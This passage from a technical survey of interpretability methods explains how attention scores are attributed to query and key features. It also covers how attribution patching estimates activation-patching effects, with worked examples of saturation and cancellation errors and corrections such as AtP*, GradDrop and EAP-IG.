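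Surprisingly many heads need steering to stop one word from being copied. Kamath and colleagues suspect self-repair, in which heads in later layers attend to "Sally" when the steered heads stop doing so. When they froze the attention patterns of all the heads they weren't steering, they needed to steer fewer than half as many heads for the same effect. This supports their suspicion, though freezing blocks all changes in the other heads' attention, not only compensating ones. The result also means the number of heads "responsible" for a behaviour depends on what the experimenter allows the other heads to do.

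The attributions also explain how "Sally" came to carry information about "Aunt". Another set of heads matches "first name" features in the query with "title preceding name" features in the key, which are active on words like "Aunt" and "Mr.". These heads then record at "Sally" that the previous token was "Aunt".

An attention head with a simple label can rely on several independent matches between query and key features. For example, when the prompt mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and ends with "Aunt Mary", "Mary" features on the query side match "token after 'Mary'" features on the key side. Separately, aunt-and-uncle features on the two sides match each other. The cross terms between these two kinds of match are weak, so a single pair of directions couldn't reproduce the attention score.

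For the World War II question, the important heads paired "correct answer" features on the key side with the query-side offset and with query features that indicate the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question. These heads therefore always tend to attend to correct answers, and do so more strongly when the model has to choose one. Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "correct answer" features on the tokens of answer B, sometimes also adding them to the tokens of A or C. They take the resulting changes in the model's answer as validating the mechanism.

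Their third example is a comparison made inside the attention score. When asked to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?", the model said "Yes". With "red" in place of "yellow", it said "No". Both answers traced back to fairly generic features on "banana", which didn't explain the difference. But different heads carried the information in the two cases. Pairing "banana" with "yellow" raises the score in what they call *concordance heads* and lowers it in *discordance heads*, while pairing "banana" with "red" does the opposite. A graph with frozen patterns includes the result of this comparison but doesn't show how the model computed it.

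To test this account, they used the "yellow" prompt and steered the query-side input of these heads, adding a "red" feature and suppressing a "yellow" one. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer flipped to "No". Scaling the output of even one such head could flip the answer. Turning "No" into "Yes" took larger changes than the reverse, perhaps because a statement has to pass several checks to count as correct.

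The same heads also respond differently to "18+5=23" and "18+6=23". In the correct equation, a feature for numbers separated by an interval of 5 matches the "5". Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model computes the sum and then compares it with 23.

In *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), QK attribution explained an attention pattern that looked random. A head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The attribution showed an Ivory Coast feature in the query matching a Zambian feature at "a". An earlier head had written the Zambian feature there after attending to the name of a Zambian charity. Other tests suggested that the head responds when one place doesn't fit with another. If so, replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" should weaken the attention, and it did, from 0.87 to 0.08. For 51 other African countries,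 the median was 0.27. This kind of test is valuable because it changes the text itself, so it doesn't depend on the features being right.

### What a split score leaves out

The softmax normalizes attention scores across positions, so the effect of one score on the output depends on the others. Suppose a head can attend to "Sally", another name, "Tom", or the first token. One feature pair adds 4 to the score of any name, and another adds 2 to the score of an aunt's name.

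| | "Sally" | "Tom" | Opening token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the "name" pair | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Score from the "aunt's name" pair | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Attention weight | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.002 |
| Weight without the "name" pair | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Weight without the "aunt's name" pair | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

The QK attribution for "Sally" lists the "name" pair first, but removing that pair barely changes the weight on "Sally", because the score for "Tom" falls by the same amount. The smaller pair makes the head attend more to "Sally" than to "Tom". An analyst can find this by comparing the attributions at every position, but Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to pick out the comparisons that matter. Luger and colleagues note that a head could implement a rule such as "attend to A if present, otherwise B" by scoring A higher, and that their own analysis would not reveal such rules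 because they examine one query and one key at a time.

Positional encoding causes another difficulty. Features can represent GPT-2's position vectors, but many newer models use rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions, so the same two features produce different scores at different distances. The split is still exact if it includes the rotation, but distance doesn't get its own term. If a text mentions several aunts, the head should presumably prefer the most recent, but Kamath and colleagues leave open how it would do so.

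*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) decomposes weight matrices, rather than activations, into subcomponents and computes how each pair interacts at each distance. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) also decomposes weights, and applies the method to GPT-2 small on the "Mary" prompts. It identifies a few query components and a "names" key component behind one negative head's attention from "to" to "Mary", and confirms that ablating such components shifts the attention pattern.

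Reconstruction errors leave more of an attention score unexplained than of a linear quantity, because the score is a product of a query and a key, and both contain errors. If features supply 8 of the 10 units on each side, the score is 100 but feature pairs account for only 64. In the World War II example, error terms also hide what the "correct answer" features receive from other tokens. The analysis therefore shows how the model uses these features, but only partly what activates them.

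Even a complete attribution describes only one prompt. Luger and colleagues studied a head that, among other things, attends between the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". Attributions on individual examples suggested that it did this for all years from 1000 to 1999, but when they tried every year in a fixed prompt, it attended strongly only up to 1986. They also re-examined the head that selects multiple-choice answers and found no multiple-choice questions among the texts that activate it most. It seems to attend to whatever content the model has marked as relevant, so "correct answer" described its role on that prompt well but is too narrow a description of the head in general.

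### Explaining the attention weight directly

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr et al., 2026) explains the attention weight after the softmax. Its method, ACC++, looks for a small set of inputs to a head that, if removed, would lower the head's attention weight on a chosen token below a threshold. The method needs one forward pass and no trained features. A singular value decomposition of $W_{QK}$ gives pairs of directions, one for the query side and one for the key side. Each candidate input, or *signal*, is what one earlier component wrote along one of these directions.

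To rank the candidates, ACC++ uses *integrated gradients*, which add up first-order effects along a path. The path here scales all the scores from zero to their recorded values. If candidate $m$ contributes $c_{mj}$ to the score at position $j$, and $p_j(t)$ is the attention weight when all scores are multiplied by $t$, the candidate's credit for the weight on position $s$ is

$$\text{IG}_m = \int_0^1 p_s(t)\Big(c_{ms} - \sum_j c_{mj}\, p_j(t)\Big)\, dt$$

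The bracket compares what the candidate adds at position $s$ with what it adds on average across all positions. In the "Sally" and "Tom" example, this formula gives the "name" pair a credit of 0.15 and the "aunt's name" pair 0.39, which reverses their order. Together, the two credits account for the increase in the weight on "Sally" from one third when all scores are zero to 0.88.

ACC++ then removes candidates in order of credit, recomputing the softmax each time, until the weight falls below the threshold. For the "Mary" prompts, the threshold is 2.5 divided by the number of tokens the head can attend to, which is 0.17 for 15 tokens. The method repeats this for the heads that wrote the removed signals, and so builds a circuit back towards the input. These are the average circuit sizes on the "Mary" prompts, compared with an earlier version called ACC:

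| Model | Nodes, ACC | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, ACC | Edges, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |

Franco and colleagues say that ACC's linear approximation of attention introduced spurious components. This is plausible, but ACC++ also defines its candidates more finely, and the table shows only the combined effect of the two changes. ACC++'s smaller circuits agree with those found by patching about as well as ACC's larger ones did. Ablating the signals substantially changed performance on the "Mary" prompts while barely altering the residual stream, whereas ablating random signals had a much weaker effect.

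The signals are not always easy to interpret. Franco and colleagues had a language model describe each one and tested whether the description fitted the signal's strongest examples better than random ones. By this standard, 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B were interpretable.

Tracing a separate circuit for each prompt can also reveal differences that an average would hide. In GPT-2 small, one of the heads that copy names receives different signals depending on the order of the names. In "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", several earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and the copying head responds to that signal. When the name to be copied comes first, the head relies on more general signals about repeated structure. However, ACC++ doesn't trace what caused an MLP to write a signal, so its circuits stop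 at any MLP that wrote one.

### Replacing the heads themselves

A single head may be the wrong unit to explain if several heads compute something jointly, which researchers call *attention superposition*. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tested this by training a sparse substitute for an attention layer that reuses the original heads' patterns. When each feature could use only one head, the substitute usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. They describe their results as preliminary, and Luger and colleagues say they know of no confirmed example of attention superposition in a real language model.

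*Low-rank sparse attention*, or Lorsa, replaces an attention layer with thousands of small heads that each write in a single direction, with only a few active at a time. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) reports that these heads were as interpretable as autoencoder features in automated ratings. It also claims an advantage in finding circuits, especially for features that several original heads compute together. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University combined Lorsa with transcoders to build *complete replacement models*, which replace both the attention layers and the MLPs. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs built from such a model for Qwen3-1.7B and lists the query and key features that explain where each Lorsa head attends.

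Using Lorsa heads makes the graph more complete but adds another approximation. A frozen pattern comes from the original model, whereas a Lorsa head computes its pattern with newly trained QK weights. An explanation of why a Lorsa head attends to a token therefore applies to the original model only if training reproduced how the original computes where to attend, as well as its outputs.

Even reproducing the patterns can be hard. Jermyn and colleagues tried to rebuild them from features that each have one query direction and one key direction, but struggled to match the originals closely with a reasonable number of active features. Lorsa allows more complex QK circuits, but Luger and colleagues point out that the added complexity makes them harder to interpret. They add that because each Lorsa head writes in only one direction, a single behaviour such as copying may be spread across many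 heads.

### Testing for a chosen property

An analyst who already suspects what a head is matching doesn't need a full set of features. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, collect queries $q$, keys $k^+$ that match the query on some property, and keys $k^-$ that don't, and compute

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q\, k^{+\top}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q\, k^{-\top}\big]$$

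If the two sets of keys differ only in the property, everything else cancels in $\Delta C$. A singular value decomposition of $\Delta C$ then gives the query and key directions that represent the property. In a toy model with two known properties, the method recovered the right number of directions for each as long as the head had enough dimensions for both. When it didn't, the head mixed the properties, and the method couldn't separate them.

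In Llama 3.1 8B, Lee and colleagues studied heads that pick out items of a requested category from a list. Each of five categories, such as fruits and animals, needed only one direction. Swapping two items' keys within the resulting five-dimensional subspace moved attention from an item in the requested category to one outside it. The same swap within random subspaces of the same size had much less effect. But some attention did not move, so the heads were also using other information.

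They also gave the model lists of objects in labelled boxes and asked which box held a particular object. Some heads attended to the right box based partly on the object's place in the list, which took two or three directions to represent, and partly on its identity, which took nine or ten. Changing either one moved some of the attention, and changing both moved most of it. They could then divide the attention score into a part for place, a part for identity and an unexplained remainder. The remainder is a sign that something is missing, but it doesn't identify the missing property, which the analyst has to think of first. If the subspaces for place and identity overlap, the share given to each also depends on which is removed first.

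### Tracing credit through queries, keys and values

Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, trace credit for a prediction from the output back to the input tokens, without trained features or interventions. Their method, Unpack, uses recorded normalisation denominators but doesn't take the attention pattern as given. At each head, it assigns credit to the earlier components that contributed to the values, keys and queries, then repeats this for those components.

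On 100 "Mary" prompts in GPT-2 small, the best version gave the most credit to the correct name on 97% of prompts, compared with 21% for the corresponding version that follows only the keys. This shows that following the keys alone is not enough. None of Chen and colleagues' six versions follows only the values, so the comparison doesn't measure how much freezing attention worsens the results.

Simple copying would also give credit to the correct name, so as a more specific test they traced the score of the wrong name, "John", which appears twice. Its first mention received a credit of 22.2 and its second only 7.3. In control prompts where no name repeats, the name in the second position received 23.9 for predicting itself and 8.7 for predicting an unrelated name. The low credit for the second "John" fits the known suppression of the repeated name. The first mention also received more credit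 than the second in all five Pythia models they tested, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

Unpack can also start from an intermediate head. When it started from the heads that copy "Mary", it ranked the heads that steer attention away from "John" as the strongest influence on the copying heads' queries, which matches what Wang and colleagues had found by patching. But Chen and colleagues had to restrict the ranking to influence on queries. Without that filter, MLPs and early heads rank higher just because so many paths pass through them.

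The amounts of credit also depend on Unpack's convention of giving queries, keys and values a third each at every head. Chen and colleagues have tested the method only on this task, and they stress that it describes what the model computed on one input, not what the model would do if something changed.

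## Estimating patching effects with gradients

Activation patching needs a separate forward pass for every component tested. DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a single 1,024-token prompt, so patching them all would take 2.7 billion passes (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *AtP*). Attribution patching estimates all of these effects from a single gradient computation, but the estimates can fail when a patch moves an activation far from its recorded value.

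### A first-order estimate of a patch

Let $M$ be the output metric, such as the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". Let $a$ be an activation on the recorded prompt and $a'$ the same activation on a second prompt. Patching measures $\Delta = M(a') - M(a)$. A Taylor expansion around $a$ gives

$$M(a') = M(a) + \nabla_a M \cdot (a' - a) + \text{remainder}$$

Attribution patching drops the remainder:

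$$\hat{\Delta} = \nabla_a M \cdot (a' - a)$$

If a head's output differs between the prompts by $(0.5, -1)$ and the gradient is $(2, 0.5)$, the estimated effect of patching the head is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$.

Two forward passes provide the activations on both prompts, and one backward pass provides the gradient for every activation. These three passes are enough for any number of estimates, and each component then needs only a dot product.

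Nanda compared the compute needed for activation patching and attribution patching on GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 attention heads. Patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass, which together use about as much compute as four forward passes, or 30,000 times less. He admits the comparison is somewhat unfair, since a sensible researcher would patch whole layers first and split up only the ones that matter.

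The gradient can come from either prompt. Nanda mostly takes it on the prompt with the wrong answer and estimates which activations would restore the right one. Kramár and colleagues take it on the prompt with the right answer and estimate which replacements would disrupt that answer. The two directions can give very different errors, even for the same component and the same pair of prompts.

Gradient estimates also fail when the effect of a patch is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the patched and unpatched predictions, as some researchers do. This divergence measures how far apart two distributions are. It is zero when nothing has changed and can't be negative, so the unpatched run is a minimum, the gradient there is zero, and every component gets an estimate of zero. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) avoids this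 by using metrics such as the logit difference.

### Nanda's original comparison

Nanda developed the method at Anthropic and compared it with exact patching on GPT-2 small, using the "Mary" and "John" prompts. The estimates were close for the outputs, queries, keys, values and attention patterns of individual heads, and for the outputs of most whole layers, but poor for the residual stream and the first MLP. They were good enough to recover the rough outline of the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found.

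The errors in the residual stream were just as large when Baroni and colleagues removed LayerNorm. Nanda had a separate explanation for the first MLP, which in GPT-2 small seems to act as an extension of the token embedding. There are only about 50,000 tokens, and a point halfway between the embeddings of two names doesn't correspond to any of them, so there is little reason to expect the model to behave linearly between the two embeddings.

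A later comparison suggests that these results depend on the model. *RelP* (2025) reports the correlation between attribution patching and exact patching over 100 prompts of the same type:

| Patched activation | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 large |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 0.753 | 0.740 |
| Attention outputs | 0.979 | 0.461 |
| MLP outputs | 0.195 | 0.006 |

The estimates for attention outputs are excellent in the small model, as Nanda found, and mediocre in the large one. The correlation for MLP outputs in GPT-2 small looks worse than his account suggests, but this kind of correlation is sensitive to outliers, and a very poor estimate for the first MLP might be enough to lower it.

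Nanda presented attribution patching as a way to generate hypotheses for more rigorous tests. He expected it to fail when a few crucial attention weights start very close to zero or one, when a circuit relies heavily on MLPs, or when the activations are many layers before the output.

### Saturated attention

Kramár and colleagues searched Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters for important components that attribution patching misses. One common cause of these misses is *saturation*, where the input lies on an almost flat part of a nonlinear function's curve. The gradient there is close to zero, even if the patch moves the input to a much steeper region.

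Suppose an attention head attends to two positions with scores 8 and 0 and values 1 and −1. Its weight on the first position is $p = 1/(1 + e^{-8}) = 0.9997$, and its output is $2p - 1 = 0.9993$. If a patch lowers the first score to 0, the weights become equal and the output falls by 0.999 to 0. Before the patch, the slope of the output with respect to the first score is $2p(1-p) = 0.00067$. The gradient estimate multiplies this slope by the score change of −8, which gives a drop of only 0.005.

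| Change in the first score | Exact change in output | First-order estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 → 0 | −0.762 | −0.420 |
| 4 → 0 | −0.964 | −0.141 |
| 8 → 0 | −0.999 | −0.005 |
| 0 → 8 | +0.999 | +4.000 |

From the first row to the third, the exact effect grows while the gradient estimate shrinks, so ranking three heads like these by the estimate would reverse their true order.

The last row reverses the patch, so the gradient now comes from the run with equal weights, where the softmax is steepest. The estimate is four times too large and implies an output of 4, although a weighted average of 1 and −1 cannot exceed 1. For finding important components, this overestimate is less harmful than the earlier underestimate. An exact run will reveal that an effect was exaggerated, but researchers are unlikely to check a head with an estimated effect of 0.005.

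Small attention weights cause the same problem as large ones. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that an attention weight $\alpha$ close to zero becomes large only after its score has risen by about $\log(1/\alpha)$. For a weight of 0.01, this is a rise of 4.6, which brings the weight to about 0.5, while linear extrapolation from the gradient at 0.01 gives 0.06.

Saturation also occurs in real models. Kramár and colleagues had Pythia-12B name the country that Barcelona is in, patched in activations from the same question about Beijing, and compared each component's true rank with its estimated rank. Many of the components that attribution patching ranked far too low were queries and keys, and patching many of these changed an attention weight substantially. This makes sense because queries and keys feed directly into the softmax. Recomputing the softmax exactly, and using the gradient only after it, removed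 many of these errors.

Values and head outputs don't pass through the softmax of their own head, though they can still affect the attention of later heads. GeLU is also flat for strongly negative inputs. To reduce this problem, Kramár and colleagues patch MLP neurons after the activation function instead of before it. Exact patching gives the same result at either point, but patching after the activation removes one nonlinearity from the gradient approximation.

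### Direct and indirect effects that cancel

The other cause Kramár and colleagues identify is *cancellation*. When a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers have opposite signs, a small error in estimating either one can be large relative to their sum.

Suppose that patching a head raises the metric by 3.0 directly and lowers it by 2.7 through later layers, for a total effect of +0.3. If the gradient gets the direct part right but overestimates the size of the indirect part by 10%, the estimated total is $3.0 - 2.97 = 0.03$, which is 90% too small. If few other components have effects above 0.1, this head should rank near the top, but the estimate places it among components that hardly affect the metric. If the overestimate is 15%, the estimated total has the wrong sign.

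Self-repair creates this kind of opposition because later components counteract the change. To check whether cancellation explained the neurons that attribution patching had missed, Kramár and colleagues divided each neuron's direct effect by its total effect. The ratio is 10 in the example above. For the three most underestimated neurons they highlight in Pythia-12B, the ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. The first two ratios fit the explanation well. The third neuron had no direct effect to cancel, so if cancellation was the cause, it must have been between different indirect paths.

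Kramár and colleagues blocked the gradient through one layer at a time, which disrupts the cancellation, and found these three neurons because their estimates improved. The correction helped less when they averaged over many prompts. Effects that nearly cancel on one pair of prompts often don't on another, so averaging the absolute values of the estimates already makes such neurons harder to miss.

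Self-repair can also lead to overestimates. Nanda points out that backup heads adjust their attention nonlinearly, so they may compensate for a missing head by the end of a full patch, but not at a constant rate along the way. The gradient can then indicate a large effect where exact patching finds almost none. Nanda considers this an advantage, since the head does matter in the intact model, but it makes attribution patching a less accurate estimate of the exact patching effect.

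### Curvature in the rest of the network

Both failures are cases of a large remainder in the Taylor expansion. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error as

$$\Delta - \hat{\Delta} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^{\top} H\, \delta + \Phi(\delta)$$

where $\delta = a' - a$ is the patch, $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric, and $\Phi$ contains everything of higher order. If the patch is small, halving it halves the estimate but cuts the error to about a quarter. This is the reason to expect better results from small patches. For large patches $\Phi$ can dominate. In the saturated head, for example, the quadratic term is only −0.02, so nearly all of the error of −0.994 is in $\Phi$.

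Zhang and Wang found that the error can't be predicted from a neuron's local curvature, which is how sharply its activation function bends at its recorded input. In three model families, the curvature of the whole network with respect to an activation was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.04$). A correction based on the local curvature produced errors above 750%, which is worse than no correction. The error depends mostly on how the rest of the network responds to the patch. This is consistent with saturation, since the softmax that makes the estimate for a query inaccurate comes after the query.

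The errors are also unevenly distributed across components. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) show that four components account for 80% of the total error in an example on GPT-2. The errors tend to fall on one side of zero, and the same components tend to be wrong by similar amounts from prompt to prompt, so averaging over more prompts doesn't cancel the errors the way it would cancel random noise.

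### Scoring connections instead of components

A circuit consists of connections as well as components, and there are far more connections to test. Counting only heads, GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs in which one head comes in an earlier layer than the other. The earlier head can influence the later one's queries, keys or values, which makes 28,512 connections. Syed and colleagues call their method for estimating these effects *edge attribution patching*. If the output of an earlier component changes from $u$ to $u'$, and $x_v$ is the input of a later component $v$, the score of the connection between them is

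$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (u' - u) \cdot \nabla_{x_v} M$$

The input $x_v$ is the sum of all earlier components' outputs, so the same gradient can be used to score every connection that ends at $v$. A single backward pass again provides the gradients for the whole network. The researchers then keep the connections with the largest absolute scores and call the result a circuit.

They tested it on three tasks whose circuits other researchers had already worked out by hand: the "Mary" and "John" prompts, completing the documentation of a Python function, and completing a range of years with a later year. They varied how many connections to keep, and counted how many of the kept connections were in the known circuit and how many were not. On two of the tasks, edge attribution patching did better than ACDC, the algorithm from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery* that tests connections by exact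 patching. On the third, a version of ACDC did better.

Syed and colleagues tested the accuracy of these estimates on the Python task, where the model is small enough to patch every connection exactly. The estimated and exact scores were only weakly related, with a straight-line fit explaining 27% of the variance ($R^2 = 0.27$). The line had a slope of 0.531, which they take to suggest that attribution patching makes connections look twice as important as they are.

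The slope of 0.531 is well below 1 because the correlation between estimated and exact effects is weak, not because the two sets of scores differ much in spread. The slope of an ordinary least-squares line is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two spreads. An $R^2$ of 0.27 means a correlation of 0.52, so the ratio is $0.531 / 0.52 \approx 1.02$, and the spreads are about equal. If an analyst picks out a connection because its estimate is large, its exact effect will probably be smaller than the estimate.

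Syed and colleagues also examined individual outliers by gradually moving the activation from one prompt's value to the other's. The effect rose steeply and then levelled off, so the tangent at the starting point overestimated the full effect. The outliers they examined started at the model's embeddings. They interpret a weighted average of two embeddings as an abnormal input, which is close to what Nanda had suggested about the first MLP.

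Scores this inaccurate can still recover a circuit because the benchmark only requires sorting connections into those that belong to the circuit and those that don't, so a score of 2 is as good as a score of 1 if both are above the threshold. On the "Mary" prompts, most connections scored close to zero, and only six outside the known circuit scored beyond ±0.25. The result is weaker evidence about connections with small scores. It also depends on treating the handmade circuits as correct, although Syed and colleagues acknowledge that these are imperfect. When they used the gradient scores to discard most connections and then ran ACDC on the rest, the results on the Python task improved.

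### Two robot-control models

The good results so far come from language models, and mostly from a few well-studied tasks. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) applied attribution patching to two models that control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. They changed the instructions, for example by replacing a word with a synonym, swapping "left" and "right", or deleting the text. They patched activations in the layers that generate the movement and measured the effect on the error of the predicted action.

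The estimates matched exact patching closely in NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, with a correlation of 0.946 and a rank correlation of 0.972. In the other model, π0.5, they had no significant correlation with exact patching ($r = 0.089$, $p = 0.49$). The rank correlation was 0.097, so the estimates ranked the layers by importance hardly better than a random order would.

In π0.5, attribution patching underestimated most effects, especially in the early layers. Instructions with swapped directions caused the worst errors. In four layers, the estimate was close to zero or slightly positive, while the exact effect was strongly negative. Excluding those instructions raised the rank correlation to 0.251, which was still not statistically significant, and hardly changed the ordinary correlation. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that nonlinear effects build up over the layers between the patch and the output, and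 that swapped directions may trigger a threshold or saturation effect.

The metric may also contribute. It is a squared error, so its gradient is small when the prediction is already close to the best the model can do, as with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. π0.5 was less sensitive than GR00T to changed instructions, so its predictions may have stayed close to that best. This is speculative, and the same metric caused no such trouble in GR00T. Either way, accurate estimates in one model give little reason to trust estimates in another, even on the same task.

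### When a poor estimate still gives a useful ranking

Errors in the estimates don't affect a ranking if they leave the order unchanged. If every estimate were exactly twice the true effect, the ranking would be perfect. Even irregular errors do little harm when a few components have large effects and the rest have almost none, as is common in circuits. Suppose four components have exact effects of 2.0, 0.9, 0.04 and 0.03, and estimates of 4.0, 1.0, 0.01 and 0.08. The first and last estimates are at least twice the exact values and the third is only a quarter of it, but the two components with large effects still rank first and second.

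Kramár and colleagues judged attribution patching by this standard. They ranked components by estimated effect, ran the actual patches from the top of the list down, and counted the forward passes needed to find the components with the largest true effects. Overrating a component wastes one pass, but underrating one may put it so far down the list that it is never patched. Attribution patching beat every alternative they tried, including patching components in random groups. It did only somewhat worse when the two prompts were unrelated pieces of text, where a patch changes far more than one detail. They did not test whether the estimated effect sizes were accurate.

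So the ranking is useful for deciding which components to test with exact patching. Claims about the size or sign of an effect, such as that one head accounts for 40% of a logit difference or that a head works against the answer, need evidence from an exact run.

The ranking is wrong when errors differ between components enough to change their order, as they did for the three saturated heads. This is a particular risk in lists that mix queries and keys with head outputs, because only the queries and keys pass directly into a softmax. Checking the top of the list doesn't remove the risk, because the worst errors may be further down. Zhang and colleagues point out that a component with a large estimated effect doesn't necessarily have a large error.

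Ranking components by their exact patching effects also misses some important ones. If the model needs two components together, restoring only one may have no effect, and attribution patching will at best correctly estimate that effect as zero.

Kramár and colleagues recommend gradient estimates for small components, such as heads and neurons, but are less sure about them for whole layers. Patching whole layers exactly takes little compute. On a 15-token prompt, GPT-2 small has 180 residual stream vectors, counting one per layer and position, and more than 550,000 neuron activations. A researcher can run 180 forward passes to patch the vectors exactly and use gradients to estimate the effects of patching the neurons.

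## Correcting the gradient estimate

A researcher who doubts a gradient estimate can always measure the component's effect exactly by patching it, which takes one forward pass. A correction is useful only if it takes less compute per component than that, so most published corrections adjust every component at once with a few extra passes. Some corrections estimate the effect of patching one component alone, which is what activation patching measures, while others estimate a component's share of the effect of patching many components together.

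### Recomputing the softmax

Kramár and colleagues call their corrected method AtP*. For queries and keys, it computes the next nonlinear step exactly and uses the gradient only for what follows. If patching the query at position $i$ changes the head's attention weights from $A_{ij}$ to $A'_{ij}$, the estimate is

$$\hat{\Delta} = \sum_j (A'_{ij} - A_{ij})\, \frac{\partial M}{\partial A_{ij}}$$

The new weights come from combining the patched query with the recorded keys. A patched key can change the weights at every position that attends to it, so its estimate also sums over those positions. Recomputing these weights separately for each key would take time proportional to the cube of the prompt's length. But because a key changes only one score in each softmax, Kramár and colleagues can use a method that needs no more compute than the ordinary attention step. Correcting all the queries and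 keys takes less than two extra forward passes.

The saturated head from before has scores 8 and 0 and values 1 and −1. Lowering the first score to 0 makes both weights 0.5, so the first weight falls by 0.4997 and the second rises by the same amount. The gradients with respect to the weights are 1 and −1, so the corrected estimate is −0.999, compared with −0.005 from the plain gradient. The corrected estimate is exact here because everything after the softmax is linear. In a real model, the correction removes the error from the head's own softmax but not the error from later layers. For attention components on the prompt about Barcelona, it accounted for most of AtP*'s improvement.

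### Blocking one layer at a time

The second part of AtP*, called GradDrop, looks for components whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. It repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's $L$ layers, each time setting the gradient through that layer's output to zero. If $\hat{\Delta}_\ell$ is the estimate with layer $\ell$ blocked, the final score is

$$\hat{c} = \frac{1}{L-1} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left| \hat{\Delta}_\ell \right|$$

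The divisor is $L-1$ because blocking the component's own layer always gives zero.

In the earlier example, a component has an estimated direct effect of 3.0 and an estimated indirect effect of −2.97, which add up to 0.03 instead of the true 0.3. If the model has 24 layers and the whole indirect effect passes through one later layer, blocking that layer leaves 3.0, and blocking any of the other 22 leaves 0.03. The score is then (3.0 + 22 × 0.03) / 23 ≈ 0.16. This is about half the true effect but five times the plain estimate, which may be enough to put the component on the list for exact patching.

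GradDrop averages absolute values, so its score has no sign and can be well above zero even for a component whose effects really do cancel. The score therefore helps to find components but does not measure their effects. GradDrop also needs $L$ extra backward passes, although reusing intermediate results halves that number. On Kramár and colleagues' overall measure of the compute a search needs, recomputing the softmax without GradDrop often does better than using both. Adding GradDrop helps mainly when there are badly underestimated components to find.

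Neither correction guarantees that the search has found every effect. Kramár and colleagues also patch random subsets of the components and compare the subsets that contain a given component with those that don't. This gives an upper confidence bound on the effects the search has missed, if the effects of patched components roughly add up.

### Averaging gradients along a path

EAP-IG, which Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov introduced in 2024, combines edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. It replaces the gradient at the recorded input with an average over $S$ points on the way to the second prompt:

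$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (u' - u) \cdot \frac{1}{S} \sum_{k=1}^{S} \nabla_{x_v} M \Big|_{t_k}$$

At the point $t_k$, each activation is $1 - t_k$ times its recorded value plus $t_k$ times its value on the second prompt. Another version mixes only the inputs, and the model recomputes the rest.

In the saturated head, the slope with respect to the first score is 0.001, 0.005, 0.035, 0.210 and 0.500 at scores of 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0. The average slope, with half weight for each of the two ends, is 0.125. Multiplying it by the change of −8 gives −1.001, which is nearly exact. Averaging works here because it includes the steep part of the curve that the path crosses, whereas the recorded point lies on the flat part.

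Computing the scores takes $S$ forward and backward passes per prompt, however many connections there are, because all the activations move together. Moving them together also changes what the scores mean. Suppose the metric is $M = u + v - uv$, with $u$ and $v$ both recorded at 1 and replaced by 0. Either component alone is enough to keep $M$ at 1, so patching only one has no effect. When both move from 1 to 0 together, the slope with respect to $u$ rises from 0 to 1 and averages 0.5, so $u$ gets a score of −0.5, as does $v$ by symmetry. The two scores add up to the true effect of patching both. They may be more useful than two zeros for finding a circuit, but they are wrong as estimates of the effect of patching each component alone.

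Moving one component at a time would fix this, but it would take a lot of computation. Zhang and Wang calculate that ten steps for each of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B would take 10,240 backward passes per prompt, or about 25 GPU-days for one task. Exact patching of the same heads takes 1,024 forward passes. Integrating along a separate path for every head is therefore useful for checking other approximations but not for replacing patching.

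Zhang and Wang also compare EAP-IG with plain edge attribution patching on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which uses each method's attribution scores to build circuits of increasing size and then runs them. EAP-IG's circuits had higher average performance in all six combinations of model and task tested. Their performance was closer to the full model's in the three GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 settings, but further from it in the three Gemma 2 settings. The two measures can disagree because the performance score keeps rising when a circuit does better than the full model, which can happen when the circuit leaves out components that work against the answer. Many of the reported averages are above 1, the score that would match the full model.

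### Modifying the softmax gradient

Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, identify another reason why gradients vanish in attention. If $s_j$ is the score of position $j$, $A_j$ its weight and $g_j = \partial M / \partial A_j$, then

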